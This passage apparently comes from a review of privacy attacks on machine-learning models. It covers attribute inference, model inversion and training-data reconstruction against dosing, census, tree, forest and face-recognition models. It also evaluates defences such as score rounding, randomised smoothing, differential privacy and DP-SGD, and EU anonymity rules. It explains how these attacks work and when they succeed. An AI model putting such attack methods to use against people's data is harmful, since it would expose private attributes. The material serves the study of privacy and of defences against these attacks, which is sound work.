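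Mehnaz and colleagues doubt that the weight a model gives to the hidden attribute explains much, because the hidden attributes in their marriage and census trees had similar importance scores, yet the census tree leaked far more. But those scores measure something different from influence. Their counts of clear cases, people for whom exactly one candidate value returned the true label, come closer to it:

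| Target model | Clear cases | MCC of CSMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage survey, network | 7% | 0.05 |
| Marriage survey, tree | 16% | 0.11 |
| Census, tree | 26% | 0.44 |
| Census, network | 28% | 0.44 |

For the census models, which have two classes, these percentages equal how often switching the attribute changed the label. For the survey models, they may miss cases where the label changed from one wrong label to another. On this measure, influence and leakage rise together, as Wu and colleagues would predict. But four models trained on two data sets are weak evidence, and the two hidden attributes also differ in how common each answer is.

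### Overfitting

A model overfits when it predicts its training records better than new ones. Yeom and colleagues work out how this affects the warfarin attack in a simple case. Suppose half of all patients have a genetic marker that changes the predicted dose by $\tau$. The model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ for training patients and $\sigma_D$ for others. The attacker chooses whichever answer brings the predicted dose closer to the real one. The attribute advantage is then

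$$\text{Adv} = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_S}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_D}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its average. With $\sigma_S$ = 5 mg and $\sigma_D$ = 10 mg, the formula gives:

| Effect of the marker on the dose | Correct, training patients | Correct, others | Attribute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 54% | 52% | 2 points |
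| 10 mg | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| 40 mg | almost 100% | 98% | 2 points |

Overfitting puts patients in the training data at extra risk only when the marker's effect is neither too small nor too large. In the last row, the model exposes nearly everyone, but the attribute advantage is close to zero. Overfitting can therefore explain why people in the training data are more exposed than others, but not why a model exposes both groups.

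In tests on 4,819 warfarin patients, the attribute advantage for both genes rose as the models overfitted more. The same attack failed on Netflix ratings, where the hidden attribute was whether a user had rated a particular film. Each user had 17,769 such fields, so any single field probably had too little influence to matter. Mehnaz and colleagues likewise doubt that attribute inference is a realistic threat to data with very many fields.

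Jayaraman and Evans found that being in the training data made no difference to how exposed a patient was, even though their network, trained on Texas patient records, was clearly overfitted, with 61% accuracy on its training records and 46% on new ones.

A model can also reveal its training data without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues wrote a malicious training procedure that added disguised markers for every training record, so that anyone with the secret keys could test whether a given record had been in the data. A network trained this way on handwritten digits barely overfit and lost only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, but the test identified training records almost perfectly. Because the training procedure was sabotaged, the experiment shows that a network can store this information, but not that it does so under ordinary training.

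### Predictive power

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model leaks more about a hidden feature the more that feature helps it predict the outcome. Write $h$ for the hidden feature, $k$ for the known ones, $y$ for the true label and $p_f$ for the probabilities that follow from model $f$. The predictive power of the hidden feature is

$$U_f = E\left[\log p_f(y \mid h,k) - \log p_f(y \mid k)\right]$$

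averaged over the true values of $h$ among people with that label and those known features. The reason it governs the leak is Bayes' rule:

$$p_f(h \mid y,k) = \frac{p_f(y \mid h,k)}{p_f(y \mid k)}\; p(h \mid k)$$

The left side is the attacker's estimate after consulting the model. The last term is the conditional prior, which is the same whichever model they attack. The logarithm of the fraction averages to $U_f$, so a model with greater predictive power gives the true values a higher probability on average.

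In the smoking example, 55% of people smoke. If the model correctly puts the chance of lung disease at 73% for smokers and 22% for non-smokers, the attacker calculates an 80% chance that an ill person smokes, which is the true share of smokers among ill people. With a cruder model that gives 60% and 40%, the attacker calculates 65%.

Zhang and colleagues note an apparent conflict with the overfitting account, because for a given performance on the training data, a model that overfits more predicts less well for new people. But the two groups study different questions. Yeom and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the population's patterns and ask what else the model reveals about its training records, while Zhang and colleagues ask how well the attacker can learn those patterns.

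The theorem also requires a good estimate of the conditional prior and an attacker who uses everything the model reveals. Real attacks do not fully meet these conditions, so the 2015 face experiments, in which the more accurate networks were harder to invert, do not refute the theorem.

Mehnaz and colleagues accept that predictive power explains class reconstruction but deny that it explains attribute inference. Their decision tree, trained on census data, predicted low earners more accurately than high earners, yet CSMIA was right about marital status for 87% of high earners and only 65% of low earners. However, 86% of the high earners were married and 65% of the low earners were single, and the attack mostly predicted the more common status in each group, so its accuracy reflects how mixed the groups were. These results show that overall accuracy is a poor guide to attribute inference,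 but they do not contradict the theorem, which concerns how much the hidden attribute helps the model predict a class, not how accurately the model predicts it.

Class reconstruction also weakens the objection that a model reveals only general patterns. In a face-recognition model, the class "Ana" represents one person, so anything the model has learned about that class is information about her.

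### What the explanations predict for each family

| | Linear model | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Set by the attribute's weight, the same for everyone | Confined to branches that test the attribute | Varies from person to person |
| Overfitting | Small with few features and many records | Grows as branches isolate individuals | Depends on size, data and training |
| Predictive power | Misses effects that cancel out between groups | Can capture an effect within one group | Can capture such effects with enough data |

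If an attribute raises the predicted risk for men and lowers it equally for women, a linear model may give it a weight near zero and leak nothing about it. A decision tree that splits by sex first could still leak the attribute for both groups.

Different results fit different explanations. Linear regression on the warfarin data leaked a gene with a large effect on the dose for people both inside and outside the training data, which points to influence and predictive power. The evidence on trees is mixed. The 2015 attacks on the steak and marriage surveys worked much better on people in the training data, as expected from overfitting. But Mehnaz and colleagues found that their attacks on the census tree worked equally well on people inside and outside its training data, with similar results for their other models. On the census data, a tree and a network of similar accuracy had a similar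 share of clear cases and leaked equally. None of the three explanations implies that one type of model is inherently leaky, since each depends on what a particular model has learned and how closely it fits its data.

### Exposed groups behind the average

If an attack is correct for 95% of a group of 100 people and no better than a coin flip for 900 others, its overall accuracy is only 54.5%. That average greatly understates how useful the attack is to someone who can identify the smaller group.

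Mehnaz and colleagues used LOMIA to infer marital status from the census network, and the attack was right for 85.9% of women and 62.4% of men. About the same share of women and men were clear cases with a correct answer, so that doesn't explain the gap. The network also predicted income more accurately for women, but across racial groups the researchers found no consistent link between the network's accuracy and the attack's. They don't report how often an attacker could guess correctly from sex alone. If most of the women in these data were single, guessing "single" for all of them would usually be right, even without the model.

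Kabir and colleagues tested whether correlations in the data affect attack accuracy. They made nine versions of the 2019 census data, strengthening the correlation between marital status and income among women while weakening it among men. As the correlations changed, the attacks became more accurate for women and less accurate for men. Because the experiment varied the correlation itself, it is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups that may differ in many ways.

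An attacker needs no auxiliary data to estimate which groups have strong correlations. In a group where marriage and income are closely linked, switching between "married" and "single" tends to change the confidence score more than in other groups, and in opposite directions for high and low earners. Kabir and colleagues report that attacking only the most exposed groups is much more accurate than attacking the whole data set and takes far fewer queries.

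These targeted attacks still exploit general patterns, so someone with good data on the same groups might do as well by imputation. But the two methods have to be compared on the same people, because an attack that does worse than imputation on average may still do better for one group. Similarly, the white-box attack on the Texas network found Hispanic patients whom imputation had missed.

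## Which defences work for which kind of model?

A provider can change what the API returns or change how it trains the model. Changing what the API returns works for any model family, but it does nothing against an attacker who has the model file.

### Rounding the confidence scores

In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding the API's scores as a defence for the softmax regression model that recognises 40 faces. Their black-box attack changes one pixel at a time and depends on tiny differences in the score, which rounding hides. When the API rounded scores to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no picture.

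Rounding scores to the nearest 0.1 stops the attacker at the start of the search. With 40 people, a blank picture scores about 0.025 for each of them, which rounds to 0. A one-pixel change would have to double that score to move the rounded value to 0.1, so the attacker sees no change whichever pixel they alter and never gets past the blank picture. Rounding makes little difference to a client who only wants to know whether a photograph shows Ana.

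The researchers did not test attacks adapted to rounding. An attacker could change many pixels at once, which moves the score further, or use a label-only attack, which needs no scores. *Robust Privacy* also tested a service that sometimes returns a random wrong label. When the service returned the true prediction 95% of the time, a label-only attack on a face network still reached 71% attack accuracy, compared with 73% without the defence.

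### Giving nearby inputs the same answer

Label-only attacks work by finding small changes to an input that change the label. *Robust Privacy* proposes hiding these changes with a method called randomised smoothing:

1. Make many copies of the submitted record and add different random noise to each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Return the label that the model gives most often.

If $h$ is the original model and $\xi$ is bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the protected model is

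$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[h(x+\xi) = c]$$

Suppose the top label wins at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and no other label wins more than $p_B$. Every input within a distance $R$ of the record then gets the same label:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. With shares of 90% and 10% and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, $R$ is 0.64. The service estimates the shares from a limited number of copies, so it accepts a small chance of error. If that chance is 1%, someone who sees the label and guesses which of two such inputs produced it will be right at most 50.5% of the time.

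The researchers first tested the defence on boosted trees that predict which patients are high-risk from 100,000 insurance records. The attacker knows everything about a patient except their age, sees the label "high risk", and searches for the youngest age that would still produce it. The search stops at 60, so the result is a range of possible ages. The service used 5,000 noisy copies per query:

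| Noise ($\sigma$) | Model accuracy | Median range of possible ages |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 23.5 years |
| 0.6 | 92.9% | 27.7 years |
| 1.0 | 84.2% | 30.0 years |

Widening the range by six and a half years cost 16 percentage points of accuracy, which is a poor bargain for a medical model. The defence did much better on a network that recognises 1,000 celebrities. The attacker used BREP-MI, the label-only attack that looks for a latent code with plenty of room around it, and the service used 100 copies per query:

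| Noise ($\sigma$) | Recognition accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 73% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

The paper's headline result, a fall to 4%, requires a $\sigma$ of 0.10. At a $\sigma$ of 0.08, using 100 copies instead of 10 raised recognition accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6% and cut attack accuracy from 12% to 8%. But with 100 copies, each query takes 100 times as much computation as it would without the defence.

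These figures may overstate how well the defence works. The unprotected network recognised all 1,000 test photographs, which suggests that some or all of them came from its training data. The service also returned a label even when it could not confirm the distance $R$, so the formal guarantee does not cover this experiment. The attacker used BREP-MI's recommended settings without adapting them to the noise.

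Copying the model is a more serious gap. In a separate test on small colour pictures, an attacker could still train a copy from the protected model's labels, and the copy got worse mainly when the protected model did. LOKT, another label-only attack on faces, trains surrogates in a similar way and then inverts them. The study didn't include LOKT, but smoothing may offer much less protection against it.

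Some measures protect data without changing what a client can learn from a prediction. Vijayan and colleagues report that encrypting data in storage and in transit reduced an attack's accuracy on census data from 87% to 50%. A client with permission to query the model still receives readable predictions, so it is unclear how encryption could have had this effect.

### Limiting a sensitive feature in a tree

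A decision tree's training algorithm chooses which questions the tree uses and where. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues modified it to control where the tree could use the infidelity question from the steak survey. For each of 12 positions, they trained trees on 100 random samples of the data and ran their white-box attack.

The trees predicted steak preferences best when infidelity came first, and the attack was then only 1% more accurate than always guessing "no". The attack also tended to fail when infidelity came last. Further splits were of little use by that point, so the trees split on infidelity about one-sixth as often as when it came eighth. If a person's path through the tree doesn't include a split on infidelity, it gives the attacker no information about their answer.

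This is weak evidence for putting sensitive questions first. All the trees predicted steak preference correctly only 30–40% of the time, and always answering "medium rare" is right for about 39% of respondents. An attack can also leak serious information with only a small gain in accuracy. The attack on the published BigML tree beat a constant guess by only 3.5 percentage points, but it identified 12 people without a mistake.

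Goldsteen, Ezov and Farkash (2020), in *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training*, recommend nearly the opposite arrangement. They reason that a feature leaks less if the model relies on it less, and they reduce this reliance in three ways:

- **Penalty:** The algorithm normally picks the question that leaves the groups least mixed. A sensitive feature's mixing score is multiplied by $1+w$, where $w$ is between 0 and 1. With a $w$ of 0.5, a score of 0.40 counts as 0.60, so the algorithm is more likely to choose another question.
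- **Depth limit:** The tree can't ask about the feature near the top, where a question affects the most people.
- **Split limit:** The tree can ask about the feature only a fixed number of times.

They tried these methods on single trees, random forests and a type of boosted ensemble, using the marriage survey and applications to Slovenian nursery schools. The split limit worked for all six combinations of model and data, and each of the others worked for three. However, a method counted as working if it succeeded for at least one feature. Reducing the model's reliance on some features made it much less accurate.

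The researchers then attacked single trees to infer, for example, whether someone had described their marriage as very happy. The attacks became less accurate as the trees relied less on that answer. Two further tests support the explanation that this reliance causes the leak. Restricting other features made a tree less accurate but did not protect the answer. Making the tree rely more on the answer increased the leak, even though the tree's accuracy barely changed.

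The researchers also found that removing the question about X-rated films, the hidden attribute in the 2015 attack, did not make the model less accurate. The simplest defence in that case is to leave the question out of the training data. But an attacker with data on similar people can still guess the answer without the model. In the tests, a neural network that predicted the hidden answers from the other fields did about equally well however the researchers changed the tree.

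### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one person's record. It requires randomness in training. Let $K$ be the training procedure, $D_1$ and $D_2$ two data sets that differ in one record, and $S$ any set of models that training could produce. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D_2) \in S]$$

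for every such pair and every $S$. The number $\varepsilon$ is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger privacy. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, adding Ana's record can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the limit is 2.7 times, with 5 it is 148 times, and with 10 it is about 22,000 times. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows.

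The usual method for a table of counts is to add random noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$. In the earlier lung disease example, 40 of the 50 ill people smoked. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the hospital might publish 41 smokers and 9 non-smokers. An attacker can learn little from these numbers about whether Ana was one of the 50, but can still learn that about four in five ill people smoke. An attacker who knows that Ana is ill will therefore guess that she smokes, and would make the same guess if the hospital had deleted her record.

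Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what a model reveals, but not what anyone can infer from general patterns. In their 2014 warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues note that differential privacy does not explicitly aim to keep attributes private.

### Adding noise to forests

Gorgé and colleagues tested whether differential privacy stops DRAFT, the attack that rebuilds a forest's training data from the counts at its leaves. They chose each tree's questions at random, without looking at the data, and added noise to every count. All the trees use the same records, so they share the privacy budget. With a total $\varepsilon$ of 5 and 10 trees, each tree gets 0.5, and the noise changes each count by two people on average. With 30 trees, it changes each count by six on average.

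The attacker knows how the forest adds noise and uses a solver to look for the training set most likely to have produced the published counts. The table shows the percentage of answers the attack got wrong for forests of 10 trees, each with up to five levels and trained on 100 people:

| Privacy budget ($\varepsilon$) | US census | Florida offenders | Credit-card customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 29% | 32% |
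| 1 | 19% | 16% | 24% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% | 18% |
| 10 | 13% | 6% | 16% |
| 30 | 11% | 5% | 13% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 21% | 26% |

Only the smallest budget stopped the attack from beating random guesses, and forests with that budget often predicted no better than always choosing the most common class. According to the paper's abstract, every forest that fully resisted the attack performed this poorly, but the detailed results include some exceptions, mostly forests with one or 30 trees.

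The number of trees can matter as much as the privacy budget. For the Florida data with an $\varepsilon$ of 5, the attacker's error was 18% with one tree, 7% with 10 and 25% with 30. A single tree has too few splits to reveal much. Ten trees give the attacker counts of the same people grouped in several ways. With 30 trees, the noise hides the counts, which average only about three per leaf when 100 people are spread over as many as 32 leaves.

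Gorgé and colleagues conclude that a random forest can satisfy differential privacy and still leak much of its training data. Their conclusion is convincing for privacy budgets of 5 or more, where the guarantee is weak. At a budget of 1, the attack beat random guessing by only two to six percentage points. An attacker could gain that much by knowing the most common answers, which differential privacy does not hide. An imputation baseline would help to show whether the attack recovered training data or only guessed common answers.

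The small training sets also exaggerate the loss of accuracy. Noise that changes a leaf's count by two people on average matters much more when the leaf has three records than when it has 300. A forest trained on many more people could therefore use the same privacy budget and lose less accuracy.

### The cost of privacy in a linear dosing model

For the warfarin model, Fredrikson and colleagues added noise to the function that linear regression minimises rather than to the finished weights. They trained 100 private models at each of five privacy budgets and tried to infer patients' genotypes from them.

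At an $\varepsilon$ of 1 or less, the attack predicted patients' VKORC1 genotype only about 5% better than always choosing the most common one, and it did no better on patients in the training data than on others. At an $\varepsilon$ of 5, patients in the training data were again more exposed than others. At an $\varepsilon$ of 20, the private models leaked almost as much as the ordinary one.

Small budgets gave stronger protection than differential privacy promises, because the noise was large enough to blur the link between VKORC1 and the dose, a general pattern that differential privacy isn't meant to hide. The model needs this pattern to choose the right dose, so the same noise makes it less reliable for doctors.

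To measure the harm, the researchers simulated a clinical trial with the 853 patients they had set aside. One group began with a standard 10 mg dose, another with a dose from the ordinary model, and a third with a dose from a private model. The simulation followed 90 days of blood tests and dose adjustments and estimated each patient's risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

With privacy budgets of 5 or less, the private models raised the risk of death or other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times that of the standard dose. Patients would have been safer with the standard dose at these budgets, and it leaks no genetic information because it uses none. Larger budgets made the model medically useful but no longer protected the gene, so no budget provided both privacy and medical usefulness.

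The way a method adds noise also affects how well it protects privacy. When the researchers tried publishing an artificial data set with noisy counts instead of a private regression model, the data set revealed more about VKORC1 than the regression did at every privacy budget they tested.

These results apply to the methods available in 2014. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* has since proposed a different way of adding noise, tested it on the same consortium's data, and presented it as an improvement on the dosing study's method. Better methods can lose less accuracy for a given privacy budget, but a model that doses by genotype must still reflect the link between the gene and the dose.

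### Private training for neural networks

The standard way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using the average gradient of a batch of records. DP-SGD first limits the length of each record's gradient, so that no single record can have a large effect, and then adds noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

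Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\eta$ is the step size, $B$ is the number of records in the batch, $g_i$ is the gradient for record $i$, and $C$ is the maximum gradient length. If $C$ is 10, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to a fifth of its size.

*Robust Privacy* compared DP-SGD with smoothing on the celebrity network. With little noise, DP-SGD kept recognition accuracy at 97.3% and reduced attack accuracy from 73% to 44%. When DP-SGD reduced attack accuracy to 17%, recognition accuracy fell to 61.7%. Smoothing achieved the same protection with a recognition accuracy of 95.0%.

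The privacy budgets in this test ranged from about 3 million to 115 million. At such values the formal guarantee is meaningless, so any protection came from the practical effects of clipping and noise. The test does not show how well a network with a small budget would resist the attack, although the researchers expect that such a network would recognise faces very poorly.

Differential privacy also doesn't suit class reconstruction well. DP-SGD normally treats each photograph as a separate record, but a face classifier learns what Ana looks like from many photographs. For 30 photographs, the guarantee weakens from a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{30\varepsilon}$, which is about ten trillion even when $\varepsilon$ is 1. A provider could protect all of one person's photographs together, but then the network would hardly depend on Ana's photographs and couldn't learn to recognise her.

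Other training-time defences offer no formal guarantee, and their results have worsened as attacks have improved. Negative label smoothing and freezing early layers still reduced leakage under the retuned attack by Smith and colleagues, but on FaceScrub the reduction was much smaller than earlier tests had suggested.

The network that Torp and colleagues deliberately made sensitive to tiny changes has resisted attacks best. This defence is promising but not yet proven, because the tests did not include an attack that relies on queries alone.

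### When does a model count as anonymous?

European data-protection law doesn't require any particular defence. It applies to personal data, so an important question is whether the trained model contains any. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, addressed this question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

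The board rejects the idea that a model is always anonymous once training is finished. Information about people may remain in its parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Authorities should decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

- someone extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- someone obtaining such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident

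The test covers all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include the training data, how the provider releases the model, what other information an attacker could get, and how much time and money that would take. The opinion cites the 2015 attacks by Fredrikson and colleagues and the first GAN-based attack as evidence of what is possible.

On this approach, the same forest could pass if it is offered through an API that returns only labels, but fail if it can be downloaded with its leaf counts. An attack that costs a few dollars in queries should also count for more than one that requires the attacker to already know all but one of the training records. A provider can support its case with evidence that the model resists current attacks, but tests against only older attacks would be weak evidence.

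If a model counts as anonymous, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to running it, but the regulation still applies to any personal data that users submit. The anonymity test concerns people whose data went into training, so it does not cover a model that lets an attacker guess the genotype of someone outside the training data from a general pattern.

When the EDPB adopted the opinion in December 2024, it was still planning new guidelines on anonymisation. In the meantime, it directed authorities to guidance from 2014, under which they check whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. The board expects that AI models will very likely need a thorough assessment of these risks.
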